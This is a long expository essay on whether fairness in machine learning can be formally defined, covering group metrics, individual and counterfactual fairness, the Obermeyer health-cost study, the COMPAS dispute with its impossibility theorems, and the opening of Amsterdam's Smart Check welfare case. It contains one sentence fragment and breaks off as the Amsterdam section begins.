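# Formalising Fairness in Machine Learning: Whether It Remains an Open Problem, and What a Definition Fitted to Context Would Require

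## What fairness formulas measure

Machine learning systems are computer programs that find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. They help courts decide whom to release, welfare offices whom to investigate, employers whom to interview, banks whom to lend to and hospitals whom to treat. Researchers in the field of fairness in machine learning try to define, usually with a formula, when such a system treats people fairly, and to measure how far a given system falls short. A fairness metric is a number computed from a system's decisions and meant to measure that shortfall. Most compare protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment.

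Researchers were already debating quantitative tests of discrimination in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The debate faded by the end of the 1970s, leaving several competing notions of fairness and little clarity about when to prefer one to another. It resumed after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a risk score widely used in US courts, was biased against Black defendants.

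Whether formalising fairness is still an open problem depends on what one thinks is missing. The field may lack an agreed definition, an agreed way to choose a definition for a given use, or a reliable way to apply the chosen definition and verify the result. It could solve one of these problems without solving the others. For example, it could have a dependable method for choosing and checking a definition in each setting but no single definition that works in all of them.

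Researchers have made little progress toward agreeing on a formal definition of fairness. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, surveyed the formulas then in use and found "no firm consensus yet". *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and explains that people may consider something fair in one setting and unfair in another. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, tabulate 20 measures and note that they are often incompatible. Researchers agree more on how to describe fairness in words than on how to measure it. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) finds that all 45 of the software engineering articles it covers contain the idea that fairness is the absence of discrimination in the distribution of results, but only 19 treat fairness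 as a formal, mathematical property.

Choosing between definitions of fairness is a separate difficulty. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) observed in *Counterfactual Fairness* that a practitioner, lawmaker or judge may struggle to decide which definition suits a task, and that some definitions can increase discrimination, depending on how the protected characteristic relates to the data. The usual advice to choose with the application in mind is sound, but it does not provide a method for choosing.

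Operationalising a principle means turning it into measurements, thresholds and steps that an engineer can carry out and another person can check. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which looked at material published outside academic journals, found that such operational definitions were less common than statements of principle and varied between domains.

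### Four counts and the rates built on them

Most group metrics are calculated from a table with four cells. Suppose a system flags some people, and a record later shows who had the outcome it was meant to predict, such as an unpaid loan, a new offence or an illness. Each person falls into one cell, depending on whether they were flagged and whether they had the outcome. The figures below are invented and cover two groups of 100 people each.

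| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the outcome, flagged (true positives) | 32 | 16 |
| With the outcome, not flagged (false negatives) | 8 | 4 |
| Without the outcome, flagged (false positives) | 12 | 16 |
| Without the outcome, not flagged (true negatives) | 48 | 64 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 44% | 32% |
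| False discovery rate | 27% | 50% |
| False positive share | 12% | 16% |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome: 40 people in Group A and 20 in Group B. The true positive rate is the share of those people whom the system flags, 32 of 40 and 16 of 20. The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome, 12 of 60 and 16 of 80. When both rates match across groups, the system satisfies equalised odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced. They write it as

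Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1,

where Ŷ is the system's decision, Y the true outcome and A the group. The invented system passes exactly. In both groups it misses 20% of the people with the outcome and wrongly flags 20% of the people without it. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates. They had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the good outcome, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group.

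An official who works through the list of flagged people will find a larger share of mistakes in Group B. The false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, is 12 of 44 in Group A (about 27%) and 16 of 32 in Group B (50%). The false positive share divides the same errors by the whole group, which gives 12% and 16%, and so measures how heavily mistaken flags fall on a community. Group B fares worse on both measures because it has more people without the outcome, so the same 20% error rate wrongly flags more of them. It also has fewer true positives, so those mistakes make up a larger share of its flags. The mathematical work around the COMPAS dispute proved that such conflicts between measures are unavoidable in most real settings.

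The selection rate is the share of each group that is flagged, regardless of outcome, here 44% and 32%. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 32/44, or 0.73.

Calibration within groups applies to systems that give a score instead of a yes or no. It holds when a given score corresponds to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. If the flag in the invented example is read as a score with only two values, calibration fails, because a flagged member of Group A has a 73% chance of the outcome and a flagged member of Group B has a 50% chance.

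The table doesn't show which of these comparisons matters. If flagged people receive extra medical care, Group B may complain that a smaller share of its members is flagged. If flagged people are investigated for fraud, Group B may complain that half of its flagged members did nothing wrong, and Group A may complain that its members are investigated more often.

### What a gap between two rates can prove

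Demographic parity is the simplest of these criteria and among the most criticised. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work, raise two objections. A firm could satisfy the criterion by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages were equal. The criterion also rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. In the invented example, a system that made no mistakes would flag 40 people in Group A and 20 in Group B, for an impact ratio of 0.5, so it would score worse on this criterion than the error-prone system it replaced.

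Gajane and Pechenizkiy point out that demographic parity does not rely on the recorded outcome, which makes it useful where that record is suspect, as they think it often is in employment, housing, credit and criminal justice. If the record is distorted, little is lost when demographic parity rules out a predictor that matches it perfectly.

Error-rate criteria also have a limit, which Hardt and colleagues proved for their own proposal. They call a measure oblivious if it depends only on the joint statistics of decision, group and outcome. Two situations can produce identical statistics even when the features, group and outcome depend on one another differently in each, and intuition would judge them differently. No oblivious measure can distinguish such situations. For example, the table would be the same whether the 16 people wrongly flagged in Group B were flagged because of unpaid bills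 or because of their postcode. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a related case in which a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another until the two biases cancel in the totals. Detecting this falls under process fairness, which concerns how a decision is made.

Two ways of coding the same legal rule can give opposite verdicts on the same data. US employment regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The invented figures for 200 people fail this test, with an impact ratio of 0.73. But *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the rule that allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points between the rates, and the same figures pass that version because their gap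 is 12 points.

Ferrara and colleagues object to both kinds of fixed threshold because neither accounts for sampling error. They propose instead a hypothesis test that starts from the assumption of no disparity and rejects it only if chance would rarely produce a gap so large. For large groups, they derive a margin of error for the difference in selection rates. Applied to the invented table, their formula gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 25 points, so the data are compatible with no disparity. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to roughly 8 to 16 points, which would be strong evidence of a disparity.

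For small groups, where any of the four counts of selected and unselected people is below 30, they switch to a Bayesian estimate, which combines a weak starting assumption with the data. Even this estimate has what they call a resolution limit. If a system rejects half of all applicants, the test can detect a disadvantage in a subgroup of ten only if at least nine members are rejected. If it rejects 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in any subgroup smaller than 35, even when every member is rejected.

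The limit is most severe when auditors combine characteristics, such as ethnicity with sex and age, because each combination leaves fewer people to count. A test that finds no unfairness towards such a small group does not show that the system is fair to it. This part of the problem remains open because there is too little data, which a better definition would not fix.

### Similar people, similar treatment

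Group metrics permit unfairness to particular people as long as the averages match. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the individual instead. Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar results, and they wrote it as an inequality:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people. M is the decision procedure, which gives each person a probability for each possible decision, and Mx is the set of probabilities that x receives. The small d measures how different the two people are for the task, and the capital D measures how different their probabilities are. Suppose d is 0.1 for two loan applicants. If one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have between 60% and 80%. The procedure has to involve chance because a strict cut-off between two such applicants would give one a 100% chance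 of approval and the other 0%, which breaks the rule.

A lottery that gives everybody the same odds trivially satisfies the inequality. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker, such as a lender, assign a loss to each kind of decision, and then find the procedure that minimises expected loss while respecting the inequality for every pair of people. They showed that this is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

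The formula does not specify d, the measure of how alike two people are. Someone must supply it for each task, since a measure of which borrowers are alike can't show which heart patients are. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, in public and subject to revision, and they counted justifying it among the hardest parts of their framework. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) object in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that this approach replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair metric. If the measure of creditworthiness already reflects past discrimination in pay and hiring, satisfying the inequality will preserve that discrimination.

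I think the objection is right about where the difficulty goes, though

Dwork and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that lenders, advertisers and college admissions offices already use measures of similarity, mostly without publishing them, and that people can at least challenge a published measure. The choice of d also determines how groups are treated, because the inequality guarantees near-equal selection rates only when the two groups, taken as wholes, are close together under d.

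### The same person in a different group

Kusner and colleagues compare each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same, or would have had the same probabilities, had the person belonged to a different group. In simplified notation,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a),

where a is the person's actual group, x everything else on record about them, and Ŷ(a′) the prediction they would have received as a member of group a′.

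Calculating what a program would have predicted if a person's race or sex had been different requires a causal model, a set of equations stating which variables influence which, including background factors that nobody observed. Changing only the entry for race or sex in a database and running the program again is not enough, because group membership may have influenced the other entries too. Using the model, the analyst infers the person's background factors from the record, changes the protected characteristic, and recomputes everything it affects, including the prediction.

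Their red car example shows why this differs from leaving race out. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by car colour alone overcharges that group without ever using race. In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the model fixes this, because the model can then separate red cars that signal aggression from those that reflect taste.

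They also tried the method on survey data for 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They believed race and sex had affected all the scores, so they estimated how much of each score these two characteristics accounted for and made predictions from the rest. The typical error rose modestly, from 0.873 for a model using everything to 0.918 for this version and 0.929 for a second version, which inferred a hidden quantity called "knowledge".

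The causal model is harder to accept. In the second version, the equations make knowledge independent of race and sex. Someone who believes that unequal schooling affects what students know would include that effect in the model, and predictions based on knowledge would then no longer be counterfactually fair. Data cannot settle this disagreement. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and they recommend treating any such model as provisional.

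Some scholars also deny that race or sex can be a cause, because no experiment could assign them. Kusner and colleagues find that position counterproductive and point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which vary at least the perception of race. Bian and You note that the basic definition treats every causal effect of the protected characteristic as illegitimate, whereas broader versions let the analyst permit some pathways and block others. Deciding which pathways to permit is again a moral judgement that somebody has to make before the calculation.

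### The outcome on record

Every group metric above except the selection rate and the impact ratio depends on whether people "had the outcome", and somebody had to decide what would count as having it. The target variable is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. It is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another, as a postcode may stand in for ethnicity or spending for illness.

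*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial system from the inside, which researchers can rarely do. US health systems used it to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered those who scored above the 55th. The developers left race out of the inputs and trained the system to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

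The score was well calibrated for cost across the two groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it was badly biased as a measure of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the spending gap to barriers to access and to differences in how Black patients and the health system interact.

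Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the system selected them roughly 1.6 times as often as White patients. Under a four-fifths check, White patients would have appeared to be the disadvantaged group.

To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the marginal patients in both groups were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is the share expected if there were no racial gap in health at the threshold, but writers often mistake it for the effect of changing what the model predicts. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026),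 for example, attributes it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, although the paper accurately describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

The effect of changing the target comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, identical except for the target:

| Target variable | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured |
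|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Using a target closer to need nearly doubled the Black share but made predictions of spending somewhat less accurate. The share was still well below 46.5%.

The invented table shows how an audit can miss the same fault. Suppose that another 20 people in Group B are ill but have no diagnosis on record, and that the system flagged 4 of them. Group B then has 40 people with the outcome, the same as Group A, and the system flagged only 20 of them. Its true positive rate is 50%, against 80% in Group A. The audit's arithmetic was correct, but it reported 80% for both groups because it counted only recorded diagnoses. Errors in the target carry over to the metric, and changing the formula does not remove them.

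Standard data-quality checks do not necessarily reveal a biased target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured quantity. More specialised tools may do better. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the AEquity method could identify the biased target in this case using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. But the method selected from targets already in the dataset, so someone had to have recorded illness as well as cost.

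The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own set of 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This change required a decision about what the programme was for, but no new fairness formula or training method. Avoidable costs and chronic conditions are both defensible measures of who would benefit from extra care, yet on the hospital's data the choice between them changes the share of places that go to Black patients by almost six percentage points.

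## The COMPAS risk score and definitions that cannot all hold

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute compared the same score with the same kind of recorded outcome in the same Florida county, and reached opposite conclusions about its fairness. The company Northpointe makes COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Defendants answer questions about prior arrests, friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not race. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Judges across the United States consult the scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole.

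### ProPublica's count and Northpointe's reply

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 records at random and found errors in 3.75%. They counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court hearings. They treated every score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag. After they dropped people with less than two years of records, 7,214 remained, of whom 6,150 were Black or White.

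| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

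The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score did not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who did reoffend, which equals one minus the false discovery rate.

ProPublica built its case on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be flagged. Among people who did reoffend, White defendants were far more likely not to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, so it would not mislead a judge about either. Other critics of the story added that COMPAS was calibrated within both groups. In its answer, ProPublica reported Northpointe's argument that the score serves judges well because it is informative and classifies Black and White defendants correctly at about the same rate. The reporters objected that things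 looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

One objection to ProPublica's method was that its cutoff was too low. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) recalculated the error rates at every possible cutoff and found them unequal across the range, including at the higher cutoff critics preferred. Another possible explanation for the gap was that Black defendants had longer criminal records. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

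*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a more serious problem, a mistake in the construction of the two-year dataset that left it with too many reoffenders relative to non-reoffenders. The dataset's reoffending rate is 45.1%, and the corrected rate is 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders. But combining ProPublica's overall error rates with the corrected base rate lowers the PPV, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main complaint therefore still holds, and a COMPAS flag looks less reliable than either side had assumed.

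### Why the rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed with a short piece of algebra that both sides could be right. For any system that flags people,

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR),

where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and p the base rate.

This follows from counting flags in a group of N people, of whom Np will reoffend. The system correctly flags a share 1−FNR of those who will reoffend, or Np(1−FNR) people. The ratio of correct to wrong flags is PPV to 1−PPV, so there are Np(1−FNR)(1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags. Dividing that by the N(1−p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

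Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 40%. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend and the system flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so there are 500 flags and 200 of them are wrong. The false positive rate is 200 out of the 500 people who will not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, 400 people will reoffend, the system flags 240 of them, and 160 of its 400 flags are wrong. The false positive rate is 160 out of 600, or about 27%. Although PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, people who will not reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

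The derivation does not depend on how the system makes its predictions, so the constraint applies equally to better algorithms and to human judges. When base rates differ between groups, the three rates can match only in degenerate cases, such as a system that never wrongly flags anyone.

The identity splits the gap in false positive rates in ProPublica's data into three factors. The rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The base-rate term, p/(1−p), was 1.63 times as high. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of White ones, which multiplied the gap by 1.38. Flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to reoffend than flagged White defendants, which multiplied it by 0.85. Unequal base rates therefore explain much of the gap. The rest comes largely from applying one cutoff to both groups when White defendants' scores clustered at the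 low end and Black defendants' scores were spread evenly.

Unequal error rates matter more when being flagged as high risk has larger consequences. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the two racial groups is then the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added a year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants would serve 2.4 months more.

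A court that closes one gap between the groups has to open another. It could keep PPV equal and lower the Black false positive rate to match the White one, but Chouldechova calculated that the score would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Or it could equalise both error rates, by setting separate cutoffs for each group, and let PPV differ. If COMPAS had the White error rates in both groups, 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged White defendants. Chouldechova thought this second option may be better in at least some cases. Northpointe's point was that a flag would then no longer mean the same thing for everyone.

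### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a separate result at about the same time. It covers scores that express a probability, with no cutoff. They set three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- the same average score in both groups for people who turn out to have the outcome;
- the same average score in both groups for people who turn out not to have it.

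The last two are the counterparts, for scores, of equal false negative and false positive rates.

The core of the proof fits in a few lines. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. If the score is calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome, so that

(1−p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y).

The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 40%, x must equal both 1−y and two thirds of 1−y. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the score predicts everyone's outcome with certainty and is always right.

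All three conditions can therefore hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets all three conditions, and that score may be a useless one that gives everybody the same number. A more informative score may still fail. When base rates differ, more data would not help unless it made each person's future certain, because the proof already assumes that the system knows the true probability for every combination of recorded features.

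### How much room near-equality leaves

Both theorems rule out exact equality, which few courts or companies would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, showing that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. But with a tolerance of 1% on each condition, their formula restricts scores only when the base rates differ by more than about 10.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is about 32 points. The gap in ProPublica's data is 12 points, so the approximate theorem constrains a score like COMPAS at the 1% tolerance but not at 5%. This does not prove that a suitable score exists, since the bound may be looser than necessary.

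In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what the impossibility result still allows. They first searched a grid of possible values for the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV of two groups, and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. When they raised the permitted difference between the groups from zero to ten percentage points, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314. The count was highest when both base rates were near 50%.

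They then tested five real datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and census records. For each, they looked for a selection of a given number of people that would keep all three rates close across groups without reducing accuracy, and they found one in 29 of 32 cases. They conclude that a five-point margin is usually workable when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20. One failure was a German exam where the base rates were 18 points apart and few candidates overall had the outcome. A census task succeeded despite a gap of nearly 21 points because its base rates were closer to one half.

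This is good evidence that near-equality is seldom mathematically impossible, but much weaker evidence that anyone can build a model that achieves it. The search had access to the outcomes, so it could pick exactly the right mix of future defaulters and non-defaulters, which a bank cannot do in advance. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

ProPublica's figures show that making the rates nearly equal could mean missing many more Black reoffenders. For White defendants, the PPV is 59.1%, the false negative rate 47.7% and the false positive rate 23.5%. If those stayed the same, rates of 64%, 52.5% and 28.3% for Black defendants would satisfy the identity and bring the two groups within five points on every measure. About 300 fewer Black defendants would be wrongly flagged, but the score would miss more than half of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Whether that is an improvement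 depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who reoffends, and no fairness metric contains that information.

A developer can also narrow the gaps between groups on several metrics at once without fully closing any of them. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjust a model's outputs after training to reduce the gaps in selection rates, error rates and predictive value together. They report improvements on all three with little loss of performance.

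Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that some inequality is unavoidable across two of these criteria. For a system that flags people, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the system's predictive signal (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate). In ProPublica's table, the signal is at most 0.29 and the base-rate gap is 12 points, so the minimum is about 3.5 points. The actual sum is about 45 points. Their experiments on COMPAS data and two income datasets suggest that the minimum is achievable, because equalising the error rates exactly did not reduce predictive signal in the group that was harder to predict. However, the bound leaves out PPV, which is where the trade-off would appear.

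Much of what ProPublica measured therefore resulted from a choice, although the theorems show that some conflict was inevitable. The theorems do not establish which choice was right, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the choice depend on how the score is used. A screening test that leads to a second look may call for equal false negative rates, and a decision to detain someone may call for equal false positive rates. A doctor who compares a clinical score with a single threshold needs the score to be calibrated, because it is hardly usable otherwise.

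### People, coins and rooms

Several philosophers suggest instead that if sensible criteria conflict, some of them may never have been requirements of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) defends this view with an imaginary case.

Each person receives at random a biased coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms, and someone has to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the risk score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No method can be expected to do better, and this one ignores the room.

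Suppose Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land as their labels predict, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But Room A has a false positive rate of 30%, a false negative rate of 10% and a PPV of 75%, while Room B has rates of 40% and 40% and a PPV of 60%. Selection rates differ too. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, the method satisfies only calibration within groups. If the method is perfectly fair, as it seems to be, then none of the other ten is a necessary condition of fairness.

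The rates differ because Room B is full of people whose coins are close to fair and therefore hard to predict. Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors had already made a similar point about real decisions. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including clear cases far from the cutoff, so two groups with differently spread risks will have different error rates even when a decision-maker treats every borderline case alike. In an abstract on the page *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)*, Goel argues that forcing such rates to be equal can harm the groups the rule was meant to protect. On this view, it is often better to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks similarly.

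The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes a middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). As Hedden reports it, she compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. She treats a difference as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof, because the system may be erring on the side of caution with one group and of leniency with the other. In ProPublica's table the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.49 for White defendants, a difference large enough to investigate. But the ratios also differ in the coin case, at 3 and 1, where there is no unfairness. A difference is therefore the strongest evidence when an investigator can rule out that the groups' risks are simply spread differently. That is hard to do with COMPAS, because one cutoff applied to everyone would produce unequal ratios by itself.

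Hedden's argument succeeds, but only in showing that a criterion is not required everywhere. One counterexample is enough for that, and the coin case is convincing. He acknowledges that it is unlike a court. Rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, whereas race can influence both what people do and what is recorded about them. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that even a fair prediction can contribute to an unjust decision.

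Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They claim that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Predictions about coins and defendants do differ. A coin's label states that coin's own chance of landing heads, so nobody could ask for a better one, whereas a defendant's risk score is an estimate based on how other people behaved. If the score makes more mistakes about one group, the questionnaire may suit that group badly, and its members could fairly demand a better one. Unequal error rates are then a sign of a flaw that the developer could have fixed, which is never true in the coin case.

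The appeal to accurate risk estimates has a similar weakness. COMPAS is tested against arrests, but police solve only a minority of crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI clearance rates of 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, a score can be calibrated for arrest but biased as a measure of offending, just as the hospital score in Obermeyer's study was calibrated for cost but biased as a measure of illness. Treating people with similar estimated risks similarly would then carry the bias into the decision. Goel acknowledges that his approach does not suit every case.

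### Whether calibration is required everywhere

Calibration is the only statistical criterion that Hedden's argument does not rule out, so it is the natural candidate for a universal requirement, but it would not be a complete definition of fairness. Suppose a court gave every Black defendant in Broward County a risk score of 51% and every White defendant a score of 39%. These scores match the groups' base rates, so they would be perfectly calibrated within both groups. With a cutoff at 50%, the court would detain all the Black defendants and none of the White ones. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient, and Goel warns that it provides little guarantee of equitable decisions.

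Calibration is disputed even as a minimum requirement. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them may not be for others. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, so someone has to decide on non-statistical grounds which groups count.

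The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects the calibration requirement. It argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not conclude that a process is unfairly biased merely because its assessments are not calibrated across groups, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be held to a different standard. If that is right, adjusting a score afterwards to reduce unequal false positive rates can at least be considered. The comparison with hiring is less persuasive where a judge reads the score as a probability, because an interviewer's impression is not a numerical estimate. If a score of 60% corresponds to a 50% probability for one group, the score is wrong for that group.

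A requirement weaker than calibration might avoid the conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, it can be satisfied alongside equalised odds in non-trivial cases. But a score that satisfies Spanning but not calibration need not mean the same thing in each group, and a consistent meaning across groups was the main reason for wanting calibration.

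Adding more criteria does not solve the problem either. Smola and Smola proved that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. If the recorded features of two groups are distributed differently, some further comparison between the groups will be unequal, however many the system has already passed. This holds even when base rates are equal. The result has limited practical force because a "criterion" in their proof can be almost any numerical comparison of the two groups, including many that nobody would regard as a matter of justice. On the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two most informative criteria was too small to measure, though these criteria were mathematical constructions rather than familiar metrics. Like the impossibility theorems, their framework does not cover individual or causal definitions of fairness.

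None of these results makes a universal definition logically impossible, since someone can still hold that one criterion is correct everywhere and accept the consequences for the others. The objection to this is Hedden's own observation that the harm done by a violation depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which vary with the use. Judges have consulted COMPAS scores when deciding whom to hold before trial and whom to send to drug treatment instead of prison. If a flag leads to detention, the people with the strongest complaint are those flagged wrongly, among them 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. If it leads to help that might have prevented a new offence, they include the 48% of White reoffenders who were not flagged.

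## Amsterdam's welfare check and a definition chosen for its setting

Amsterdam's welfare department chose its fairness metric by considering how being wrongly flagged for investigation affects an applicant. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen social assistance applications for ones that needed investigation. The national government had already used an algorithm to build risk profiles in the childcare benefits system, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over this in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the city's attempt to do better, from the first plans for Smart Check to its cancellation.

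Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes doubtful ones to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes unannounced. Payments may arrive late during an investigation. In more than half of these cases, investigators find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to start fewer investigations, find errors in a larger share of them, and show less bias than its caseworkers did.

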